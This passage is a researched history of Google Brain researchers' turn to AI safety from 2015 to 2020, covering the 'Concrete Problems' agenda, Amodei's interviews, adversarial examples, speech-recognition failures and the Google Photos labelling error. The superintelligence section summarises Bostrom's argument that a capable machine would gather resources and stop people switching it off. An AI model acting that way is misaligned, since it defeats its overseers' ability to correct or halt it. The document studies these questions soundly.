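# How AI researchers at Google Brain turned to safety and reliability, 2015–2020

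## Google Brain and the debate about AI risk around 2015

Google Brain was Google's deep-learning research team. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started it in 2011, and Google merged it with DeepMind, the company's other large AI laboratory, in April 2023. The team became known for building more capable systems. It improved Google's speech recognition, helped rebuild Google Translate and released TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that many other groups adopted. Between about 2015 and 2020, some of its members also began to study how such systems fail. They published a research agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), with colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, and ran their own experiments. This was unusual at the time because many people in the field regarded talk of AI risk as speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build.

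### How a speech recogniser learns

A speech recogniser converts a recording into text. For decades, most AI researchers would have tried to build one from explicit rules, but such rules handle exceptions badly. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a history of Google Brain for the New York Times Magazine, gives the example of a cat detector whose rules require pointed ears, so it rejects a Scottish Fold, a breed with drooping ears. Speech also has many exceptions, because accents differ, people mumble, and the same word sounds different at the end of a sentence.

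A neural network works without the rules, using many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. The recording enters the first layer as a list of numbers that describe the sound, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible letter or word. "Deep" learning means learning with many layers. Lewis-Kraus explains that in an image network, the first layer detects edges, later layers detect shapes made of edges, and even later ones detect faces. A speech network builds up from brief patterns of sound to larger ones in a roughly similar way.

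The network learns its weights from labelled data, which here means many recordings that engineers have collected with correct transcriptions. The weights start out random, so the first output is gibberish. A program compares the output with the correct transcription, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network transcribes well. This method, in which a person has supplied the right answer for every example, is called supervised learning.

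"Error" needs an exact meaning before a program can reduce it, and the objective function supplies one. It is the formal measure of success that training maximises or minimises. Dario Amodei, who had recently left Google Brain for OpenAI, offered the speech recogniser as an example in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks to humanity (Conn (2016), in *Transcript*). His measure was the word error rate, which engineers usually calculate as

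word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the speaker actually said. If someone says ten words and the recogniser gets one wrong and drops another, the rate is 2/10, or 20 percent. In practice engineers often train on a smoother stand-in, such as the probability that the network gives to the correct transcription. A tiny change to one weight seldom flips a whole word, so the word error rate itself gives the program little to follow.

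People choose the objective function, and they leave things out. The word error rate, for example, counts every word equally, so a speech recogniser is penalised as much for dropping "the" from a doctor's dictation as for dropping "not".

After training, engineers measure the error rate on recordings they kept out of training, because a large network can do well on its training examples by something close to memorising them. But the test recordings usually come from the same source as the training recordings. If both were made in quiet rooms, a low error rate is little evidence that the recogniser will work on a phone call from a train. This matters once the recogniser becomes a deployed system, meaning one that a company has put into real use. Its test score is then distinct from its reliability, which is how consistently a system does what its designers intend under the conditions of use.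 Lewis-Kraus remarks that it is no tragedy if a network takes 1 percent of cats for dogs, whereas people want firmer assurances from a self-driving car.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning works without a list of right answers. Take a simple video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The learning program, called the agent, receives the picture on the screen and picks one of three moves: left, right or stay. The game returns a new picture and a number, the reward, which is 1 when the ball breaks a brick and 0 otherwise. The objective function is the total reward over a game, often with later rewards counted for slightly less:

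total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ is a number a little below 1.

At first the agent moves at random. Occasionally the ball hits the paddle and breaks a brick, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the moves that led to the reward more likely. The agent's play improves over many games. Two things make this harder than supervised learning. The reward may arrive long after the move that earned it, so the program has to spread the credit over a series of moves. The agent also has to try moves that look worse than its current best move, because otherwise it can't find out whether they are better.

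The objective in reinforcement learning can be the probability of winning instead of a running score. Amodei gave this as the objective for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Unlike a speech recogniser, a reinforcement learning agent acts, and its actions change what it encounters next. A bad experiment in a video game loses one ball, but it can do much more damage in robots, self-driving cars and the control of power in Google's data centres, which Amodei named as other uses of the method.

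### The team and its neighbours

Lewis-Kraus dates the start of Google Brain to early 2011, when Dean, a senior engineer who had joined Google in 1999, ran into Ng in an office kitchen. Ng was a Stanford professor who consulted for Google and had helped to set up a small neural-network project inside X, its laboratory for unconventional ideas. Dean gave the project the fifth of his time that Google let employees spend on side projects, and Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience, joined soon after. Within about a year, the speech group had replaced part of Google's old recogniser with a neural network and obtained the largest gain in quality in 20 years. The "cat paper" followed in 2012. The team showed a network millions of unlabelled stills from YouTube videos and found that it had formed a stable pattern for the face of a cat.

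The group had fewer than ten members when it moved from X into Google's main research organisation, and about a hundred by 2016. Ng left in the group's second year and went on to lead AI research at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the late 1960s, joined as Ng was leaving.

Google Brain's research was closely tied to Google's products, so an idea could go from a research paper to the general public in about two years, and its faults could reach the public too. In February 2016 Dean and Corrado proposed to the head of Google Translate that a neural network replace ten years of his engineers' code. A month later, in a trial translating English to French, the neural network beat the old system by seven points on BLEU, a measure of closeness to human translations. A gain of one point was considered very good. By November the new system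 handled much of the traffic on Google Translate, which had more than 500 million monthly users.

The team also had considerable academic freedom. Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research*, "Our researchers set their own agendas," and added that a third of the team's papers that year had authors from more than one institution. By this account, a Brain researcher could take up safety without being ordered to. However, Dean told Reddit users in August 2016 that the team did not necessarily publish the details of some work, such as machine learning for search (Search Engine Roundtable's *The AMA With Google Brain Team Teaches Us Google Won't Talk About* (2016)).

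Safety was a small part of Google Brain's work. *The Google Brain Team* (Dean, 2017), a review of the team's year, reported 27 papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences and described the work under nine headings. The "AI Safety and Fairness" section was a single paragraph covering the 2016 agenda, the privacy of training data and a method for removing one form of discrimination from a model's predictions. The review was a company blog post, written as publicity, but Google had no obvious reason to understate its work on safety and fairness.

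DeepMind was a separate laboratory that Demis Hassabis and his colleagues founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale, as Splinter's *The case against killer robots* notes, so concern about the technology existed at DeepMind before any of the events at Brain. According to *Google Brain AMA*, Tom's Hardware's account of the Reddit session, a Brain intern helped to shape a core component of AlphaGo, and the two teams met regularly about health care. But Brain was in California and DeepMind in Britain, and findings about one group's researchers do not apply to the other's.

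OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and Ilya Sutskever, a former Google research scientist, as research director. Its funders committed $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. The text has since changed in one place. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the original, which said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now ends that phrase at "possible". The new laboratory gave Brain researchers a second place to do similar work, and Amodei was among those who moved.

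Brain and DeepMind remained separate until 20 April 2023, when Google combined them as Google DeepMind under Hassabis. In a message to staff, he promised faster progress and systems built "safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Playing catch up in A.I* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind its competitors.

### The argument over superintelligence, 2014–2016

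Meanwhile, people outside machine learning had started a public argument about AI. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Superintelligence", a book about machines that would surpass people in practically every intellectual task. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, including a trivial or badly specified one. He also argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. He concluded that researchers should solve the problem of control before such a machine exists, because they might not get a second attempt. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings, which newspapers covered extensively.

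The Future of Life Institute tried to turn the alarm into a research programme. It drafted an open letter, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015 and made it public on 12 January. The letter had four paragraphs and came with twelve pages of research topics, grouped by four questions an engineer would have to answer: whether the system meets its specification, whether the specification was right, whether the system can withstand attack, and whether people can still correct a system they got wrong. More than 150 people signed initially, among them Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. The physicist Max Tegmark, who circulated the letter, wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning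 the field. He got it, but the text was so broad that readers cannot tell from a signature which danger, if any, the signer had in mind.

Ng gave the best-known reply. He told a reporter that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) lists the reporter's article under 27 February 2015. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, and he used it again in 2017. In the interview that Splinter carries, he said that dangerous AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he saw no path to it from the software he and others were writing, and so no productive way to work on the problem. He pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than any person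 could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did, which suggested to him that human-level AI needed quite different algorithms. In a written answer published in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which was limited by the supply of labelled data. He thought the fear of killer AI was drawing attention and resources away from a real problem, the loss of jobs.

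Commenters in a forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, found a weak point in the comparison. Work on Martian overpopulation is plainly useless until several other things have happened. The analogy assumes that the same is true of early work on AI safety, which is the point in dispute. Ng's claim about method was stronger. He said that nobody could name concrete work to start on right away. A list of problems that researchers could study on existing systems would answer that claim, but a better argument about superintelligence would not.

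Many machine-learning researchers seem to have shared his impatience. They judged work by measured improvement on a data set or a game, and they could not measure a machine that did not exist. The loudest warnings also came from outside their field, from a philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur. Neural networks had a history of embarrassing promises, too. In the late 1950s the United States Navy expected the Perceptron, an early network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. It did none of these things, and neural networks fell into disrepute. They were later revived, and Hinton told Lewis-Kraus of that revival, "we oversold it". People who had lived through this history, or had learned from those who had, could be expected to distrust large claims about AI, including claims about its dangers.

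It is harder to say how common the attitude was, since the evidence consists of remarks and impressions. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, who watched all four White House symposia on AI in 2016, recalled that speaker after speaker insisted that talks should stick to short-term issues, and then described research problems that had to do with control, transparency and bias. Dean took a similar position in the Reddit session. He was not worried about an "AI apocalypse", Information Age reported, but he was concerned about "AI safety and policy" and the lack of diversity among researchers. A researcher could therefore reject Bostrom's scenario and still see problems with existing systems.

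### Evidence of a change of mind

Showing that researchers' concerns changed, and why, takes more than one kind of evidence. Researchers' own accounts are the most direct evidence of their motives, but they often date from after the event, and those who changed direction have more reason to talk about it than those who did not. Observing working systems can show that there were failures researchers could have noticed, and when, but not that a particular failure influenced a particular researcher.

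A research agenda records what its authors considered a problem and how they wanted colleagues to see it, but it takes little work beyond the writing. Experiments take months, so they are better evidence of commitment, and their results also help show whether the worry was sound. A case study follows one system or one career closely enough to connect cause and effect, though people tend to pick striking cases. The only evidence for the size of the change comes from surveys and from counts of papers, people and jobs, and the results depend heavily on who answers the survey and what is counted as safety research.

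## What the researchers said about their reasons

### The paper and its announcement, June 2016

The statements closest to the events are in the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which appeared on 21 June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They thought AI was likely to be overwhelmingly good for humanity, but they were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Because companies were using machine learning on a larger scale and with less human control, they thought it was worth asking whether the existing research on accidents would still be adequate. They wrote that even small accidents in factories and health care would do harm and could give the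 public good reason to lose trust in AI. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to judge.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did not focus on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, the subject of much public discussion. The researchers thought that invoking such machines could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did not call the machines impossible, and they expected their own approach to help with "both short- and long-term" risks.

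Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog that the site dates 22 June. He gave much the same reason for the work: earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. But he described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures in Google's current products drove the work. The post is weak evidence of private motives, however, because Olah wrote it as "we" and few companies would announce serious faults in their current products in such a post.

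### Whom the authors thanked

The acknowledgements name 29 people. Those at Google included Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, two of Brain's three founders, and Peter Norvig, who had signed the open letter of January 2015. The authors also thanked the Brain team for a "supportive environment" and for encouraging them to publish.

The list gives no affiliations, but many of the names are well known. Shane Legg was a co-founder of DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba were at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey were at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its causes. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on the social effects of machine learning, according to his speaker's biography for Amodei and Horvitz's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*. The biography does not give the years.

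Although the paper set aside the most extreme scenarios, its authors had also talked to people who worried about superintelligence. They thanked Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to control machines far more capable than people. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, paid for some of Christiano's work.

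The list of thanks is evidence of contact, but it doesn't show whether Dean agreed with the argument or merely discussed it once, and researchers have good reason to thank the people who run their laboratory. The encouragement to publish is better evidence of support, because Google then promoted the paper on its own blog. But this support may have taken some effort to obtain. Years later, the founders of Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei, Olah and several colleagues started after leaving OpenAI, filmed a conversation about their past. One of them remembered a long period of talking to 20 researchers at Brain to build support for publishing the paper. The transcript does not label the speakers, but this was probably Olah, because he is the only founder besides Amodei who was an author, and the remark directly follows Amodei's own version of the story.

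### Amodei's account of August 2016

Amodei gave a fuller account in the interview that Conn published on 31 August 2016. Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked him how he had become interested in AI safety.

Amodei's explanation began with speech recognition, which he had worked on at Baidu before he came to Google. A recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents but do terribly on accented or noisy speech. He called such systems "brittle" and worried that they failed unpredictably and that companies were putting more of them into use. At Google, the photo service's labelling of black people as gorillas reinforced this impression. The network could not recognise that the label was offensive, and he concluded that a system could do real harm because it lacked context that any person would have.

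In the year before the interview, he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning. Its use in physical systems added to his worry, although he thought the mistakes would often be mundane. He wanted general principles, or even a theoretical guarantee, that would rule out certain kinds of failure before companies deployed these systems widely. One of his examples was controlling power in Google's data centres. Google announced that project in July 2016, a month after the paper, so it can have been a motive only if he had already heard about it inside the company. Otherwise, he was using recent news to illustrate a worry he already had.

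The state of the literature gave him a professional reason to write. He had four or five kinds of failure in mind and found that researchers had already studied each of them to some extent. But the studies were in separate parts of the field, many dealt with only one application, and a lot were older than the recent advances in neural networks. A paper that collected this work and listed what remained to be done would be useful to other researchers, whatever they thought about the distant future.

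Amodei turned last to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had been writing about dangerous AI since the early 2000s. He found their work thought-provoking, but he believed that researchers who wanted to know how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, study only the kinds of system that people had already built. He saw room for concrete work on present systems and those of the next few years, between the scattered technical papers and what he called "visionary thinking about the far future".

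He told this story out of order. In the same interview, he said he had known of Bostrom and Yudkowsky "for a while". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's writing as far back as 2005, and had thought that it all looked far away. He therefore knew the argument that AI could be dangerous about ten years before he trained a speech recogniser, so the failures he saw at work can't have introduced him to it, though they could have given him a version he could test.

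A smaller difficulty is that Amodei probably joined Google after the photo error became public at the end of June 2015. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, dates his arrival at Baidu to November 2014 and gives his time at Google as ten months. In *Improving AI*, an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Amodei said that he was at Brain for a year. He joined OpenAI around July 2016, so he probably started at Google between July and September 2015. In 2016 he said only that the error had strengthened an impression he already had, which would be true even if he arrived a few weeks later. In July 2017, though, he described it as an incident from "when I was at Google". The slip doesn't affect his argument, but he made it only two years after the event, and much of the history of Brain comes from recollections given after a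 far longer gap.

The transcriber of the 2016 interview misplaced commas, so the published text puts Christiano at Stanford and Steinhardt at OpenAI. The paper's title page lists Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford.

### Had his view changed by July 2017?

Amodei spoke more directly about the worst outcomes on 21 July 2017, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Amodei said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work, would definitely arrive eventually. He said it might quickly do a great deal of harm, for instance if it ran the stock market before it had learned to do so well. He could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't even destroy humanity, as Bostrom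 feared, if it were powerful enough and people had handled its safety badly enough.

He disagreed with people at places like MIRI who thought that disaster was the likely result, or that avoiding it required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He called it a "tail risk", an improbable outcome that is bad enough to deserve attention anyway. He thought it might well be more likely than not that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI got closer. Even then, he would not call the risk overblown, and he said that a fire alarm is worth installing even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

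Although this seems to differ from the opening of the 2016 interview, the rest of that interview makes a change of mind less likely. He told Baum that people might face the extreme scenarios eventually and that he was glad somebody was thinking about them. He described his difference with the AI safety community as "more tactical". He also said that one would arrive at the situations Bostrom described if a system more powerful than people had the problems in his paper. So within about two months of leaving Google, he accepted that catastrophe was possible.

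A difference in audience doesn't explain much either, because both interviews were for listeners who took the risk seriously. The questions differed more. Baum asked how Amodei became interested in safety and then asked about each of the five problems in turn. Wiblin asked what the dangers of superhuman AI were and why anyone should worry about them.

The audience matters more when comparing the interviews with the paper, which was written for machine-learning researchers. Amodei told Wiblin that this community was confused about AI safety. Many of its members thought it was about malevolent machines turning on their makers, or feared that any talk of safety would encourage others to think so. He considered this "a silly state of affairs". He wanted to show that research on reliable systems could avoid feeding such fears and still lead towards AGI, and he thought researchers should not mention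 AGI with every other word. He said it was an "explicit strategy" to choose problems that had both a short-term and a long-term form. For example, the same problem can appear in the short term as an error on unfamiliar photographs and in the long term as a machine that has learned in a simulation and then breaks things in the real world. The paper's phrase about short- and long-term risks supports his account, since he could not have added it afterwards.

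He also had a reason for the strategy besides persuasion. Researchers could not experiment on AGI because nobody could build one, but they could find a similar problem in an existing system, test a solution, and revise it as systems improved. He distrusted long chains of reasoning without such tests because he thought people fooled themselves easily. He was equally suspicious of the way MIRI and others discussed AGI, in abstract terms of utility functions and incentives, with many unstated assumptions. He conceded that his approach might fail if future systems were too different, but said he would be happy to have done some useful machine-learning research in that case.

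Jeff Kaufman, who was investigating the risk from superintelligence for himself, talked to Amodei early in the same month and published his notes as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). Kaufman asked why anyone would need to do this research out of concern for humanity when companies already want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei replied that companies would invest too little because much of the benefit would come in the long run. He also said there were far more promising research directions than researchers to follow them, so what the field explored would depend on what individuals found interesting. The speed of progress particularly concerned him because, if AGI came soon, people would have had little practice in giving machines complicated goals. The notes match the interview on every main point, which makes it less likely that he had adjusted his views for a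 recording.

He may still have become more certain. In 2016 he said that the things Bostrom and others wrote about would "maybe" become relevant someday, and a year later he had no doubt that AGI would come. In between he had worked at OpenAI, and he told Wiblin that a large fraction of the staff there thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI. He gave both interviews after leaving Google, so they are better evidence of what he believed at OpenAI than when he wrote the paper.

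### Goodfellow and the security of machine learning

Ian Goodfellow studied adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. In his best-known case, a change too small for an ordinary image file to record makes a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. He gave two reasons for the research in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a 2015 article he wrote while at Google. He hoped to prevent security problems and to give learning algorithms "a more accurate understanding of the tasks they solve". The second reason is scientific, since a model that can mistake an apparently unchanged panda for a gibbon has learned something different from what people mean by a panda, and a researcher would like to know what it has learned.

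By 2017, after a period at OpenAI and a return to Google, Goodfellow put security first. He told Andrew Ng, in insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017), that adversarial examples were the beginning of a new field, "machine learning security". Attackers had long been able to make a computer run the wrong code or accept a message from an impostor, he said, but now they could fool a learning algorithm even when its code was correct and its messages were genuine. Engineers had found it very hard to add security to a system that already worked, so he wanted to start before the technology matured. Ng had dismissed work on evil AI by comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he did not object to Goodfellow's concern, which was about attacks that researchers could already carry out.

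The subject also attracted Goodfellow intellectually. He had invented generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitation data and a second tries to tell it apart from real data, and he was spending about 40 percent of his time on making them more stable. A month after the interview with Ng, he gave a talk at a US Army Research Office workshop on the idea that linked these networks to security. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) contrasted ordinary machine learning, in which a program minimizes a single cost function, with adversarial machine learning, in which two sides respond to each other and the researcher looks for an equilibrium. The conflict may be artificial, as between his two networks, or real, as between spammers and spam filters, an example from ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*.

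None of these statements mentions superintelligence. Attacks also differ from accidents in being intentional, so Amodei and colleagues listed security as a related field outside their five problems, although they thanked Goodfellow for helpful discussions. In 2017 Amodei took a broader view, telling Wiblin that adversarial examples were close to one of the five, the problem of unfamiliar data, and deserved more work. Whether Goodfellow counts as a researcher who turned to safety depends on which of these definitions of safety one accepts.

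Christian Szegedy, the Google researcher who discovered adversarial examples, did not connect them with safety at first. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he recalled that they had been lying in his drawer. His interviewer observed that the original paper, "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", had treated them as a curiosity, and that people had since come to discuss them mainly in the context of safety. Adversarial examples were therefore known at Google before anyone there gave safety as the reason to study them.

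### How the founders of Anthropic remember it

In Anthropic's filmed conversation, Amodei said he and Olah started the paper while he was putting off another project, which he had since forgotten. He also remembered that people usually discussed AI safety in an "abstruse, abstract way" and that he wanted to connect it with the machine learning of the time. This second reason matches what he said in 2016 and 2017.

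Olah (the speaker is again inferred from context) called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that most of them would accept as reasonable, often because the problems were already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. In 2016 Amodei had described the existing literature as scattered work that somebody needed to bring together. Olah remembered that literature as an advantage, since a sceptical colleague could hardly dismiss a problem that the field already recognised. Looking back, he thought the list had not "held up that well" because it didn't name the right problems, but that the paper had been important in building a consensus.

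A founder who had come from physics attributed the resistance to the "AI winter", the years of disrepute that followed the field's early promises. He remembered AI researchers as damaged by that period and disapproving of ambitious claims. Worrying about safety meant believing one such claim, that AI could become very powerful.

Personal connections also played a part. Olah had met Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher, while visiting the Bay Area at 19, and the two sat next to each other at Brain. According to 80,000 Hours, Olah left university without a degree, did machine-learning research on his own and eventually got an internship at Brain. He also had a reason for studying neural networks that was unrelated to safety. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a later interview, he marvelled that different networks learn the same features and connect them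 in the same way. A forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reports that he also thought a lot about how such research could make AGI safer. Both motives led him to the same experiments, so it is impossible to tell from his choice of work which was stronger.

Amodei's emphasis changed in his later accounts. In 2016 he recalled speech recognition's failures on accents and noise. In 2023 he told Patel about the same period at Baidu and described how reliably the systems improved when he added layers or data. Kantrowitz's 2025 profile repeats the story of smooth improvement and says that Amodei grew interested in safety at Google, where he worried about the harm a rapidly improving technology could do. The two versions are compatible, and Amodei combined them in 2017 when he told Wiblin that neural networks were "very powerful but they're very unevenly powerful". But the steady gains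 from larger systems later became central to his career, so they are easier for him to remember than the failures, and interviewers are more likely to ask about them.

He and his colleagues also have a commercial interest in the story. Anthropic sells AI models and presents itself as putting safety first. Its founders cited "Concrete Problems" as part of their shared record when they introduced the company in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. By the time of the profile, investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, and critics were accusing Amodei of using safety to gain control of the technology. Evidence that he had worried about safety as an ordinary Google employee, with no company to promote, helps him answer them. The founders gain much less from admitting that the paper began as procrastination and that its list of problems has aged badly, so those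 recollections are more credible.

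## Failures observed in working systems

Amodei traced his concern to speech recognisers that failed on accents and noise and to an offensive labelling error in Google Photos. Records from 2015 cover both, so readers can judge how serious the failures were without relying on his memory. Other Google engineers had been writing since 2014 about what went wrong in machine-learning systems. In 2020, a Google Health team published a study of nurses who used one such system in Thailand.

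### Speech recognition on accents and in noise

Amodei's former laboratory at Baidu published its second speech recogniser in December 2015. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a neural network on 11,940 hours of English speech. (They listed themselves alphabetically, so Amodei's name at the front doesn't mean that he led the work.) They tested the network on several kinds of recording and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to transcribe the same clips. Two workers transcribed each clip, listening as often as they liked, and the team counted the better attempt. These were the word error rates, in percent:

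| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud, 1992 test | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| News articles read aloud, 1993 test | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, easier set | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Accents of Europeans with another first language | 17.55 | 12.76 |
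| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| News sentences read in quiet | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| The same sentences read in real noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| The same sentences with simulated noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The results for noise are the most informative, because the same speakers read the same sentences in quiet and then on a bus, in a café, on a street and in a pedestrian area. The network's error rate was 6.5 times higher in real noise than in quiet, while the human rate was 3.4 times higher. Someone who had seen only the quiet test would expect about one error in 30 words, but in noise the network made more than one in five. The team had added noise to 40 percent of the training recordings to prepare the network for such conditions.

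The network made 84 percent more errors than the human workers in real noise, but only 44 percent more in simulated noise. Engineers who tested the network only on clean recordings with noise mixed in would have underestimated the gap.

The accent results fit Amodei's story less well. The network got about one word in five wrong on Indian accents, three times its error rate on American and Canadian ones. The human workers did just as badly on the Indian accents, but most of them lived in the United States, and transcribers in India would probably have done much better.

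More training data reduced errors but did not close the gap between ordinary and noisy recordings. When the team increased the training set from 120 hours to 12,000, the error rate fell from 29.23 to 8.46 percent on ordinary recordings and from 50.97 to 13.59 percent on noisy ones. The noisy rate remained at least 60 percent higher than the ordinary one. Amodei and colleagues suspected that a greater variety of speakers, microphones and surroundings mattered as much as more hours, but they lacked the labels to test this.

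They also concluded from these results that a single system that outperformed people in most situations was "imminently achievable". They had grounds for optimism, since their previous network had an error rate of 67.94 percent on the recordings in real noise. The same figures could therefore support either confidence in steady progress or worry about reliability.

None of these English figures came from a system in public use. The network was too slow for live speech because it had to receive a whole recording before it could transcribe the first word. The team deployed a modified Mandarin version instead. The changes raised its error rate slightly, from 5.81 to 6.10 percent of characters on the team's own test recordings.

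### The Google Photos labels

Google Photos, launched in May 2015, recognised what was in users' pictures and sorted them under labels. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, saw that it had correctly labelled his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had also put pictures of him and a friend, who are both black, under "gorillas". He posted the result on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had used.

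Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, quickly apologised after the company's photo app tagged a black couple as "gorillas". A company representative said "We're appalled and genuinely sorry that this happened", and promised immediate action "to prevent this type of result from appearing" (The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015)). Zunger suggested possible causes, including obscured faces and the need to process contrast differently for different skin tones and lighting. He also said that the service had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). His remarks placed the error among other labelling failures but did not explain how the network had come to make it.

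Google Photos also made errors that were merely odd. A reporter quoted in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) found that it mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and had labelled a friend's bloody elbow "food". Like the word error rate, a simple accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight, so engineers who wanted training to avoid the worst errors would have had to decide beforehand which those were.

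In January 2018, Wired tested Google Photos on tens of thousands of pictures. Searches for many other animals worked, but "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results. Google confirmed that it had removed "gorilla" from its labels and searches after the 2015 incident. The New York Times found in 2023 that searches for gorillas still returned no results.

A block reliably stops the offensive label, and it was sensible in the first week. But it gives no evidence that the network got better at telling people from apes, and it prevents users from searching for their own photos of gorillas. Engineers can also block only the errors that somebody has already noticed. That Google kept the block for so long suggests it did not trust the network enough to remove it.

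Alciné's screenshot proved that the failure had happened, but not how often. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many pictures of black people the service had labelled and how many of those it had labelled this way, and only Google could count them.

### Technical debt

The engineer D. Sculley and his colleagues at Google studied a less visible kind of failure. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who coined it in 1992 for the extra work that hurried programming creates later. In the workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) argued that engineers could build a learning system quickly and then face a very large amount of work to maintain it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) expanded the argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and thanked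 Jeff Dean, among others.

Programmers normally divide software into parts with clear boundaries so that they can change one part without affecting the others. This is hard to do with a learned model, because training fits all its inputs together. Suppose a model predicts clicks on advertisements from the user's local time and country, and a colleague changes the log to record California time instead. When the model is retrained, it will rely more on the country, which now helps to reveal the user's local time, so the change to the clock also alters how the model treats every country. Sculley and colleagues called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

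If one of a model's inputs has always been too high, training will have adjusted the rest of the model to compensate, so correcting that input without retraining makes the predictions worse.

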